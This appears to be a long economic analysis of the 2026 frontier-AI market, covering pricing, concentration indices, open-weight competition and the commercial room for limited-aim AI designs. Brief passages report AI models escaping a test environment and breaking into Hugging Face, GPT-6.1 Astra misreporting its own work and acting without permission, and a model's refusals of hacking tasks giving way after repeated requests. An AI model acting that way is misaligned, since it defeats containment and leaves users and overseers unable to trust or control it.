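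In 2026 they also began to compete on price. OpenAI released three models called GPT-5.6 in June, then cut the price of one by 20 per cent and another by 80 per cent. In the first invented example, a frontier rival worth 95 at a price of 20 left a developer with a room of 15. If that rival cut its price by 20 per cent, the room would fall to 11, and an 80 per cent cut would reduce it to −1.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 in September. The average fell partly because customers moved to cheaper models. Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff because they found it good enough.

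This is modestly good news for limited designs, since it shows that many buyers will accept a somewhat less capable model for a lower price. Demirer and colleagues had already found that most use on OpenRouter went to models well below the best available. A design whose limits also save computing power, like the satisficer that stops at the first good draft, might sell for the same reason. But it would have to compete with ordinary cheap models, which several developers sell at thin margins.

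### Who has the customers

Among about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools through OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of spending on the two developers fell from about three quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September, according to *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, an October Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times. However, most of the spending came from AI start-ups, which probably switch developers more readily than other companies.

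Ramp's customers moved the other way. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that in April 2026, 34.4 per cent of them paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led. By October, 44.8 per cent paid Anthropic, up from 16.6 per cent a year earlier, and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, the same as a year earlier.

This index counts a company that spends $20 the same as one that spends $20 million, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out. Ramp also revises the index. Its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) originally gave October 2025 figures of 14.3 per cent for Anthropic and 35.8 per cent for OpenAI.

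*Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors, reports Ramp's figures for the week to 15 November 2026, when Anthropic received 58.7 per cent of token spending and OpenAI 37.2 per cent. According to the Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI had briefly been ahead on Ramp two months earlier, before Anthropic regained the lead by a slim margin. Anthropic may have recovered very fast, but it seems likelier that the two figures measure different things, because spending on OpenAI's tokens grew faster than spending on Anthropic's in October.

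Venture capital firms disagree about how the market as a whole is divided. Menlo Ventures estimates that 55 per cent of what companies spend on API access (which lets their own software send requests to a model) goes to Anthropic, 31 per cent to OpenAI and 9 per cent to Google. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, based on an earlier survey of large companies, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 per cent. Data from OpenRouter and Ramp can't resolve this disagreement, since large companies often negotiate contracts directly or buy models through a cloud provider.

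The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, which economists calculate by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

A monopoly has an index of 10,000, and four equal companies have an index of 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same figure. Ramp's November shares, together with its 2.2 per cent for SpaceXAI, give an index of 58.7² + 37.2² + 2.2², or about 4,800. The companies that share the remaining 1.9 per cent add almost nothing.

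The table adds figures from Menlo Ventures and from the analytics firm Similarweb, whose data on visits to AI assistants' websites appeared in the newsletter Big Technology. Where a source doesn't divide up the remaining share, the lower figure is calculated as if many tiny companies held it, and the higher figure as if one company did.

| Market | Known shares | Herfindahl index | Equal companies |
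|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp customers' token spending, November 2026 | Anthropic 58.7%, OpenAI 37.2%, SpaceXAI 2.2% | 4,800 | 2.1 |
| API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,800–2,900 | 3.4–3.6 |
| API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,100 | 2.4–2.5 |
| Visits to AI assistants' websites, about a year before August 2026 | ChatGPT 79%, Claude 2% | 6,200–6,600 | 1.5–1.6 |
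| Visits to AI assistants' websites, August 2026 | ChatGPT 57%, Claude 9.6% | 3,300–4,500 | 2.2–3.0 |

US merger guidelines from 2023 call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and every row is far above that. Du estimates a much lower index, which fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. That is still above the 2023 threshold, although Du uses an older threshold of 2,500 and calls the market moderately concentrated. The market shares behind Du's estimate are hard to check because the datasets Du describes contain prices and training costs but no sales.

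The market for a particular use can be more concentrated than the market as a whole. On OpenRouter in 2025, Demirer and colleagues found a concentration index of nearly 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. The index for all uses combined was lower because different developers led in different fields. A buyer who needs a model for one kind of work may therefore have fewer serious alternatives than the overall index suggests.

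The index doesn't measure how quickly customers switch companies. If two companies with 75 and 25 per cent of a market swapped places, the index would stay at 6,250. Anthropic lost a third of its share of the two-company total on OpenRouter when it fell from about 75 to 50 per cent, but the index for those two companies fell only from 6,250 to 5,000, and the market still looked like a duopoly.

A developer can also lose market share while its sales grow. Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 per cent in Menlo's figures. If that spending grew as fast as all business spending on AI, which Menlo says rose 5.4-fold in a year, Google's API sales more than doubled. When spending grows that fast, a developer that lost half its market share by limiting its AI's aims could still increase its sales. Its managers might panic anyway, but they would have time to reconsider.

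That protection may be ending. Token spending on Ramp rose by 42 per cent in July 2026 but by only 1.5 per cent over August and September together. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported a rise of 1.65 per cent in October. In a flat market, a developer that loses share also loses revenue. Spending on Anthropic's tokens on Ramp fell by 13 per cent in September.

### How easily buyers switch

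Most of Anthropic's customers can leave without canceling anything. Freedom Bunker reports, citing the company's share prospectus, that metered use brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. A metered customer can reduce its Anthropic bill by sending its next request to another provider, and Peterson notes that many large customers reportedly have no long-term contract.

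Some customers do switch developers. David Zhu, who runs the sales-software company Reevo, told the Wall Street Journal that it was moving from Anthropic to OpenAI to save money and to depend less on one supplier. "The honeymoon phase of being tied to one model maker is gone," he said, adding that his preference could change again. David Hsu of the software company Retool estimated that he spent about 20 per cent less with OpenAI. He had also objected to a new Anthropic rule on keeping customers' data, so price was only part of his reason for switching.

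Demirer and colleagues estimated how much business a seller loses when it raises its price, which leaderboard votes could not show. They compared companies that host the same open-weight model and found that a host that charges 1 per cent more handles about 1.1 per cent fewer tokens. In Bertrand's model, it would lose nearly all of them. In the earlier Hotelling example, the corresponding loss at the start was 1.4 per cent with strong differentiation and 1.8 per cent with weak differentiation. If so low an estimate also held for leading developers, it would therefore imply comfortable room for AI designs with limited aims.

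There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The figure measures how buyers react from day to day, but a company like Retool needs more than a day to test a new model and move its work. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some requests, so the figure partly reflects how that software weighs price against speed.

A company that already pays two suppliers has a lower cost of switching between them, because it has set up both accounts and taught its staff to use both products. In the invented example, if that cost, *s*, fell from 5 to 0, the room against the frontier rival would fall from 15 to 10. Kharazian (2026) reported in February that 16 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice as many as a year earlier. These businesses may want different products for different teams, or they may be trying both before choosing one. Any that eventually choose one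 will be easier to win during the trial than afterwards.

Data from Microsoft's Azure cloud suggest that many firms settle on one model. The share of Azure firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of the firms using more than one still did over 90 per cent of their work with a single model. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so these figures are better evidence of how firms switch between models than of how they switch between developers.

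### Where buyers are slowest to move

Companies that have built agents on a developer's platform probably find it hardest to switch. The platform controls which agents run, what they can access and what happens when a step fails, so replacing it means rebuilding much of the system. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey of organizations with at least 100 employees. Of the 75 that used OpenAI's platform, 52 had made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Spending data does not show whether a company has built its systems on a platform or is only trying it out.

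The same survey suggests that these customers may not be captive. Many buyers already know the risk. Asked for their main concern about letting a model developer control their agents, 28 per cent chose inflexibility and 16 per cent chose lock-in. A third expected to combine a developer's tools with outside ones by the end of 2026. The survey was small and its respondents chose to take part. The leading platform in its results also changed from month to month as the sample changed, so the survey is weak evidence about who is ahead.

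Consumers also seem slow to switch chatbots. More than 80 per cent of people who use AI chatbots use only one, according to the analytics firm Apptopia in Big Technology. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent only 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT the following month.

But consumer market shares changed substantially between January and September 2026. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 41.8 to 30.7 per cent, while Claude's rose from 1.4 to 14.9 per cent. Existing users may still have been loyal if many of Claude's new users had never used a chatbot before. A developer whose limits on its AI annoy consumers might therefore keep most of its existing users for some time but struggle to attract new ones.

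Programmers on OpenRouter were at the other extreme, moving to each new Claude model almost as soon as it appeared, then making an xAI coding model their most popular choice soon after its release in August 2025. People who used AI for marketing or trivia were slower, and many had not yet moved to the latest version of their preferred model.

The market has few sellers mainly because building a leading model takes billions of dollars, but it can still select quickly among models when customers can switch easily. A programmer with accounts at two developers, for example, can change models in minutes. For such customers, the evidence favours the view that a few rivals are enough to remove the room for designs with limited aims. The view that concentration leaves room for these designs is better supported for consumers and for companies with agents that would be expensive to rebuild.

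Developers earn much of their revenue from the customers who can leave most easily. According to Ramp, 1 per cent of its business customers provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from that group, and technical companies are the most eager adopters. Heavy users are also likely to give AI the long jobs that a limit would hamper most. If a limit drove away a quarter of the revenue from customers who switch easily and 5 per cent of the revenue from the rest, a developer that relied on the first group for 80 per cent of its revenue would lose 21 per cent of its total. A developer that relied on them for only 20 per cent would lose 9 per cent. Anthropic grew by selling to businesses and OpenAI by selling to consumers, so the same limit would probably cost Anthropic a larger share of its revenue.

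## What open-weight models have taken from the leading developers

In July 2026, open-weight models processed more than a third of the text on one large commercial gateway but accounted for less than a tenth of the spending. The best of them were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Customers have used open models for a lot of work, but much of it is cheap, and some of it would never have gone to the leading developers at their prices.

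### How far behind the best open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed frontier, on average, since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model then available, found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better, and counted the days between the two dates.

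The scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This standard is generous, and the average lag would be six months if the open model's central score had to exceed the older leader's.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. By the stricter standard, Kimi was already five months behind at release, and its lag grew daily until a better open model appeared.

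Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The first reason matters more for how much room a leading developer has to limit its designs, because developers can't win customers with models they haven't released.

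*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, measured the lag on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The institute also tested models on complete attacks on simulated networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and got about as far overall as Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

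A longer lag on longer jobs is consistent with followers finding those jobs hardest. But AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of the plan.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, but found its overall ability closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects more recent results, which put the lag at the upper end of the range.

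| What was measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attacks on whole networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open models | About 7 months |
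| Hacking index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's later figure for hacking is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's later figure for general ability is slightly longer than its earlier estimate of three months.

The strongest open model of the summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out on 16 July with a score of 157.3. Closed models had first passed that score on 5 March, according to Epoch AI's data, so the lag was about four and a half months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and suspected that the model does better on tests than in practice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly less capable at hacking than the newest closed models.

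### What the gap is worth to buyers

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, four months of progress is about 4.7 points. But the average gap between the best closed and the best open model from January to May was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress. The seven-month figure is higher largely because the four-month estimate counts near-ties as catching up.

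This difference could decide whether a developer has room for a limited design. In the earlier invented example, the leader's product gained 1.5 in value each month, and its room against an open-weight model was 1.5 × lag in months − 1. A four-month lag leaves room of 5, just enough for the quantilizer. At 14 index points a year, each point is worth about 1.3, so an 8-point gap leaves room of about 9.3. That is plenty for the quantilizer and almost enough for the satisficer, which lowers the product's value to the buyer by 10.

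Real buyers would not put the same value on every point of the index, which ranks models across many tests. Eight points is also roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company that uses AI to sort customer emails may have been satisfied with GPT-5 and would pay nothing for the extra points, but one that wants to hand over a day's programming might find GPT-5 useless and GPT-5.5 worth a great deal.

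### Traffic and spending

The most detailed public figures on the use of open models come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Vercel hosts websites and applications, and its gateway passes their requests to hundreds of AI models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* adds a figure for one day in August.

| Vercel's gateway, 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
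|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Almost 9% |
| 22 August | 62% | Not reported |

Anthropic received 61 per cent of spending in June for 32 per cent of the tokens. Average spending per token that month was at least about ten times as high for closed models as for open ones, and in July it was about six times as high. Some customers may have moved to more expensive open models such as Kimi K3, which would suggest that they were starting to use open models for work they pay more for.

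These customers are unusually free to switch. Vercel found that its high-volume users send work to more than 30 models on average, and that users of open models show no loyalty to any one developer. Constellation Research warns against treating one gateway as the whole market, and reports that only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open model in June.

OpenRouter's users are similar. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, calculated that open models handled 69 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in late August, counting only traffic for which the model is named. As Tunguz notes, OpenRouter's data leave out what customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so they overstate open models' share of the market.

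More conventional businesses seem to be following. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that open models' share of business token traffic rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November. The figures come from an index by Databricks, which sells software for managing and analysing company data. The index probably reflects Databricks' own customers, who already have the technical staff to try several models.

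Closed models may not have lost business despite this large shift. Their share of tokens in the Databricks index fell from 92.7 to 69.1 per cent between July and November, but their traffic would have held steady if total traffic had grown by 34 per cent over that period. Total traffic on Vercel's gateway grew by 29 per cent in June alone. If Databricks' total grew at half that rate each month, closed models handled about 28 per cent more tokens in November than in July.

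Spending figures have the opposite problem, because they can understate the revenue the leaders missed. In June, Vercel's customers sent 29 tokens to open models for every 71 to closed ones. If all that work had gone to closed models at their average price, closed developers would have earned 41 per cent more from the gateway. The real loss must be much smaller, since many customers would not have paid ten times the price, but it could still be well above the 4 per cent that the spending share suggests.

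### Whom the price cuts were aimed at

Until the summer, the growth of open models did not visibly lower prices on Vercel's gateway. The average price per token rose by almost 20 per cent in May and stayed flat in June, while open models gained share. Anthropic also appears to have charged the same for Opus 4.6 as for Opus 4.5, since 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either model in AISI's tests.

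OpenAI then cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models. The smaller cut, of 20 per cent, looks like competition with Anthropic, since Retool switched partly for a saving of about that size.

The larger cut, 80 per cent, is much more than OpenAI would need to undercut a rival with similar prices, but about what it might need to compete with open models. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. It paid $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

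One of OpenAI's models also had a close open-weight substitute. The three GPT-5.6 models score between 156.2 and 161.1 on Epoch AI's index, and the open-weight Kimi K3 scores 157.3. So competition from open models probably explains much of the larger cut, although cheaper computing could account for some of it.

Anthropic seems to have kept a premium over other closed developers. According to Blake, it received 70.1 per cent of businesses' spending on closed models in early November for 61.5 per cent of the tokens, or about 47 per cent more per token than its closed rivals. The comparison is not like for like, because Anthropic's customers may choose larger models, but it gives little sign that open models had lowered Anthropic's prices to its rivals' level.

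Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that US developers were "clearly worried", since their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open models (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). The executives could also be lobbying because they think open weights are dangerous, and Krikorian may be partial because Mozilla has long favoured open software.

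Open models can reduce a leading developer's room to build AI with limited aims even if none of its own customers would use them. If OpenAI cuts prices to keep its cheaper work from going to DeepSeek, Anthropic's customers also get a better offer from OpenAI, to the extent that the cuts cover models they would consider.

### Who publishes open weights

Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in 2023 but offered Muse Spark, from April 2026, only through its own service. In October 2026 it released a closed frontier model alongside an open one. A company that sells a closed model has a reason to keep its open model worse, so that customers keep paying for the closed one. The open model can still take low-priced work from rivals and attract programmers who may later become paying customers.

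OpenAI published the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 two days later. In Epoch AI's data, the open model scores 9.3 points lower than GPT-5, which is about eight months of progress at the current rate. Google's open Gemma 4, from April 2026, scores 12 points lower than the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro from February. Part of that gap is because Gemma is a much smaller model with a different purpose.

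Alibaba, once a leading supplier of open weights, sells access to Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus but has not published their weights, according to Epoch AI's table. The open models closest to the frontier have come from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no better closed model to protect. For them, publishing weights is a way to win users who would otherwise never try a Chinese start-up's product.

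The lag is therefore partly a business decision. If Moonshot or Z.ai started earning substantial revenue from closed models, it would have the same reason as Meta and OpenAI to keep its best work private.

### Whether open models do the same work

Up to mid-2026, open models mainly took cheaper tasks. The July shift towards DeepSeek on Vercel's gateway was concentrated in consumer products. DeepSeek's share of the tokens for personal assistants more than tripled in a month while Google's fell by more than half, and most of what Google lost went to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic received at least 72 per cent of spending in every type of work that Vercel classed as high-stakes.

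OpenRouter's users also seem willing to give up a lot of quality. In August, the models they used scored on average about 23 per cent below the best model available anywhere, according to Tunguz, and cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

That may be changing for programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Moonshot's pricing of Kimi K3 fits this view. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a public vote on text responses. That discount is modest for an open model, and a company seeking only the cheapest work would probably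 charge less.

The evidence so far suggests that open models mostly take cheaper work from the leading developers, though they increasingly compete for coding work too. When buyers of cheap work leave, a leader loses little of the revenue that helps cover its training costs. Its room to offer demanding customers designs with limited aims then depends mainly on competition from the other frontier developers.

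Where open models can do the same work, price matters at least as much as the lag. In the first invented example, the leader's product was worth 100 to the buyer and the open-weight rival was worth 90. Suppose leading models sell for 20.

| Open model's discount | Real case with a similar discount | Its price | Leader's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Kimi K3 against Opus 4.8 | 12 | 12 |
| 60% | GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.6, per task | 8 | 8 |
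| 98% | DeepSeek V4-Pro against Opus 4.5, per task | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Kimi's discount would leave the leader room for either the quantilizer or the satisficer, GLM's for only the quantilizer, and DeepSeek's for neither. The table probably understates the room against DeepSeek, because it keeps the difference in quality fixed and the cheapest models are usually weaker.

Buyers can also use an open model only for the jobs that a limited product refuses, as in the earlier example of the coding agent. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its hacking tests on open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some tasks but complied after a few repeated requests. A security company whose usual supplier restricts such work could therefore use an open model for it.

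## What happened to developers that restricted, delayed or withheld models

No company sold any of the frontier models mentioned so far as a satisficer, quantilizer or other bounded-aim design. OpenAI came closest with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, OpenAI said that users could delegate work more confidently because Astra would respect the constraints they set and was better at judging the boundaries of a task. But users choose those constraints, and OpenAI, which also claimed leading results in science and software engineering, still wants Astra to do each task as well as possible.

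The closest evidence on how buyers would treat AI designs with limited aims comes from cases in which developers restricted, delayed or withheld ordinary models. Each step can leave a buyer with less than the developer could have supplied, and *d* in the formula for room stands for this shortfall.

The substitutes differ from a limit on aims in ways that affect how buyers react. A model that refuses certain requests still does as well as it can on all the others, whereas a quantilizer does slightly worse on every job. A delay takes away nothing that customers already have. Buyers also notice a refusal at once, but they may never find out that a satisficer's product page scored 85 when it could have scored 99. Restrictions may therefore cause more complaints than a bounded-aim design, even when buyers lose just as much from either.

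### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic let only selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The public had to wait until early June for a later model, Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the meantime, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter (Globes' Israeli news report *שווי מתחת ל־1.5 טריליון דולר?*, 2026) to $11.56 billion in the second (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18 per cent in the second quarter (Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*).

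Withholding its best model probably did not cause Anthropic's growth. Its customers kept everything they were already buying, and many wanted more of its coding tool, Claude Code. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, demand for the tool was so strong that spring that Anthropic had frequent outages and ran short of computing power. A developer short of computing power may lose little by withholding a model, because it can't serve everyone who would want it. Anthropic could have charged more for a better model, but running it would have taken some computing power from Claude Code.

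OpenAI later adopted a restriction similar to Anthropic's instead of using Anthropic's to win over its customers. It first offered Astra to a few organizations, and the public version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing working attacks on software flaws. OpenAI plans to give approved security specialists a less restricted version through its Daybreak programme. When two leading developers restrict the same work, their customers have less reason to switch between them.

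### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was a harder test, because some Claude users objected to its guardrails and could buy from another developer. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model released under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a vetted few.

Anthropic also began keeping Fable users' data for 30 days, for what it called trust and safety purposes. It said it would then delete the data automatically unless its safety systems had flagged something or the law required it to keep the data. It also promised to log every time a reviewer looked at the data. Anthropic told customers that the change applied only to organizations with "zero data retention" arrangements.

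The rule made the model useless to some of the organizations it affected. Retool's contracts usually promise that it deletes all customer data, and its chief executive, David Hsu, said the company could not have kept that promise if it used Fable, "so we just never used it." Because most of Anthropic's customers lost nothing while companies like Retool lost the model's whole value, an average loss across all buyers would describe neither group well.

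The rule lasted about three months. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic dropped it for its newest models in early September, after businesses had complained and OpenAI had offered zero retention. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic announced a replacement, developed with more than 100 customers, that would still detect misuse but store the data in cloud systems that customers control. Anthropic said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the replacement was ready.

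So Anthropic looked for a way to achieve the same aim with less burden on buyers, and accepted a temporary gap in its monitoring. Competition can lead developers to make a safety measure less burdensome, or force them to abandon it. Reducing the burden was easier for data storage than it would be for a satisficer, which is designed to stop before it reaches the best result.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed while the rule was in force, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, though Digitec attributes this to higher computing costs, probably because a discount from SpaceX had ended.

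The retention rule is one of several possible reasons for the slower growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it alongside the unpopularity of three of Anthropic's Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible summer lull. Globes adds OpenAI's lower prices, stronger models from Google and Meta, and customers' growing use of open-weight models. Growth would probably have slowed anyway, because Anthropic had recently more than doubled its revenue in three months.

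The US government also interrupted sales. In June it restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* says the order barred access by people who weren't US nationals. Anthropic restored the models after the government lifted the restrictions. Some customers who gave up on Fable that summer may have wanted a supplier whose model would stay available, whatever they thought of its guardrails.

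### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work several times in late summer 2026. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, reported in August that the company had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding safety risks in Astra, which it had not yet released. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to sell. It followed a July incident in which other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

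In late September, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at handling long tasks without help. The article also reports that it misled users about what it had done more often than the previous version did, and sometimes started work without asking permission.

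OpenAI had by then paused training of its most advanced models again, though InfoCity says this pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI plans to train Astra further and base other GPT-6 models on it, so it has not written off everything it spent.

Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost* reports that OpenAI launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after it announced the cancellation. Anthropic had just started releasing its Claude 5.5 models, which it promoted as cheaper and more efficient.

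Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 per cent in the third quarter, to $10 billion. Its operating loss rose slightly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Price cuts and the popularity of its GPT-5.6 models probably explain much of the revenue growth. The quarter ended before GPT-6.1 Astra was due to go on sale, so these figures cannot include any sales lost through its cancellation. Ramp's data for October show no sign of an immediate loss, since spending on OpenAI's tokens grew faster than spending on Anthropic's.

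Even with full sales figures, OpenAI's cancelled release would provide little evidence about limits that buyers dislike, because a model that misreports its own work and acts without permission is a worse product for its users. OpenAI may have lost some revenue by cancelling, but it could also have lost customers by going ahead.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

For more than a year, Anthropic has refused to let the US military use Claude for certain purposes. This is the case most like a permanent design limit, because Anthropic has set no end date and a major buyer strongly objects. But it restricts what the customer may do with Claude and doesn't change how hard Claude pursues its tasks.

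The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives Anthropic's account of its dispute with the Defense Department. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

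In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), the government had never before publicly applied this label to a US company.

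Courts have disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one version and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

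The Washington ruling shows that a limit can worry a buyer about more than the uses it forbids. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing authorized military functions. A buyer that has seen a supplier impose two limits may expect more, and will count that risk as part of its loss from the limits.

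The direct cost to Anthropic was probably small. Government contracts provide less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, or less than about $46 million at its 2025 revenue. Its executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars, including lost business elsewhere and damage to its reputation. The Pentagon could forbid its contractors to use Claude on its projects as well as end its own contracts, so the limit put more revenue at risk than those contracts were worth. The formula for room leaves this out because it assumes that an unhappy customer can only leave.

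Meanwhile, many consumers were moving towards Anthropic. Claude's monthly US downloads rose from about 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March, then fell to 3.26 million in September, according to Apptopia figures published in Big Technology. Claude's increase from January to March was larger than the increase for all AI apps combined, so monthly downloads of the other apps fell by about 290,000 in total.

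The surge came while the dispute was in the news, and some people may have chosen Claude because they agreed with Anthropic. Others may have heard about Claude for the first time or wanted its coding tool. Downloads are also a poor measure of revenue, since many people use chatbots without paying. If support for Anthropic's position did attract customers, then a limit that one buyer won't accept can make a product more appealing to others.

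### What fast growth can hide

A restriction can cost a developer revenue even when its total revenue rises. According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.96 billion. Suppose it would have grown by 60 per cent without the retention rule. It would then have reached about $18.5 billion, so the rule would have cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion in revenue.

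If revenue would have grown by a proportion *g* without a restriction, the restriction can destroy up to

*g* / (1 + *g*)

of that revenue before sales fall below the previous quarter's. At a growth rate of 10 per cent, a loss of more than 9 per cent would be visible as a decline. At 47 per cent, the hidden loss could be as large as 32 per cent, and at 144 per cent it could be 59 per cent.

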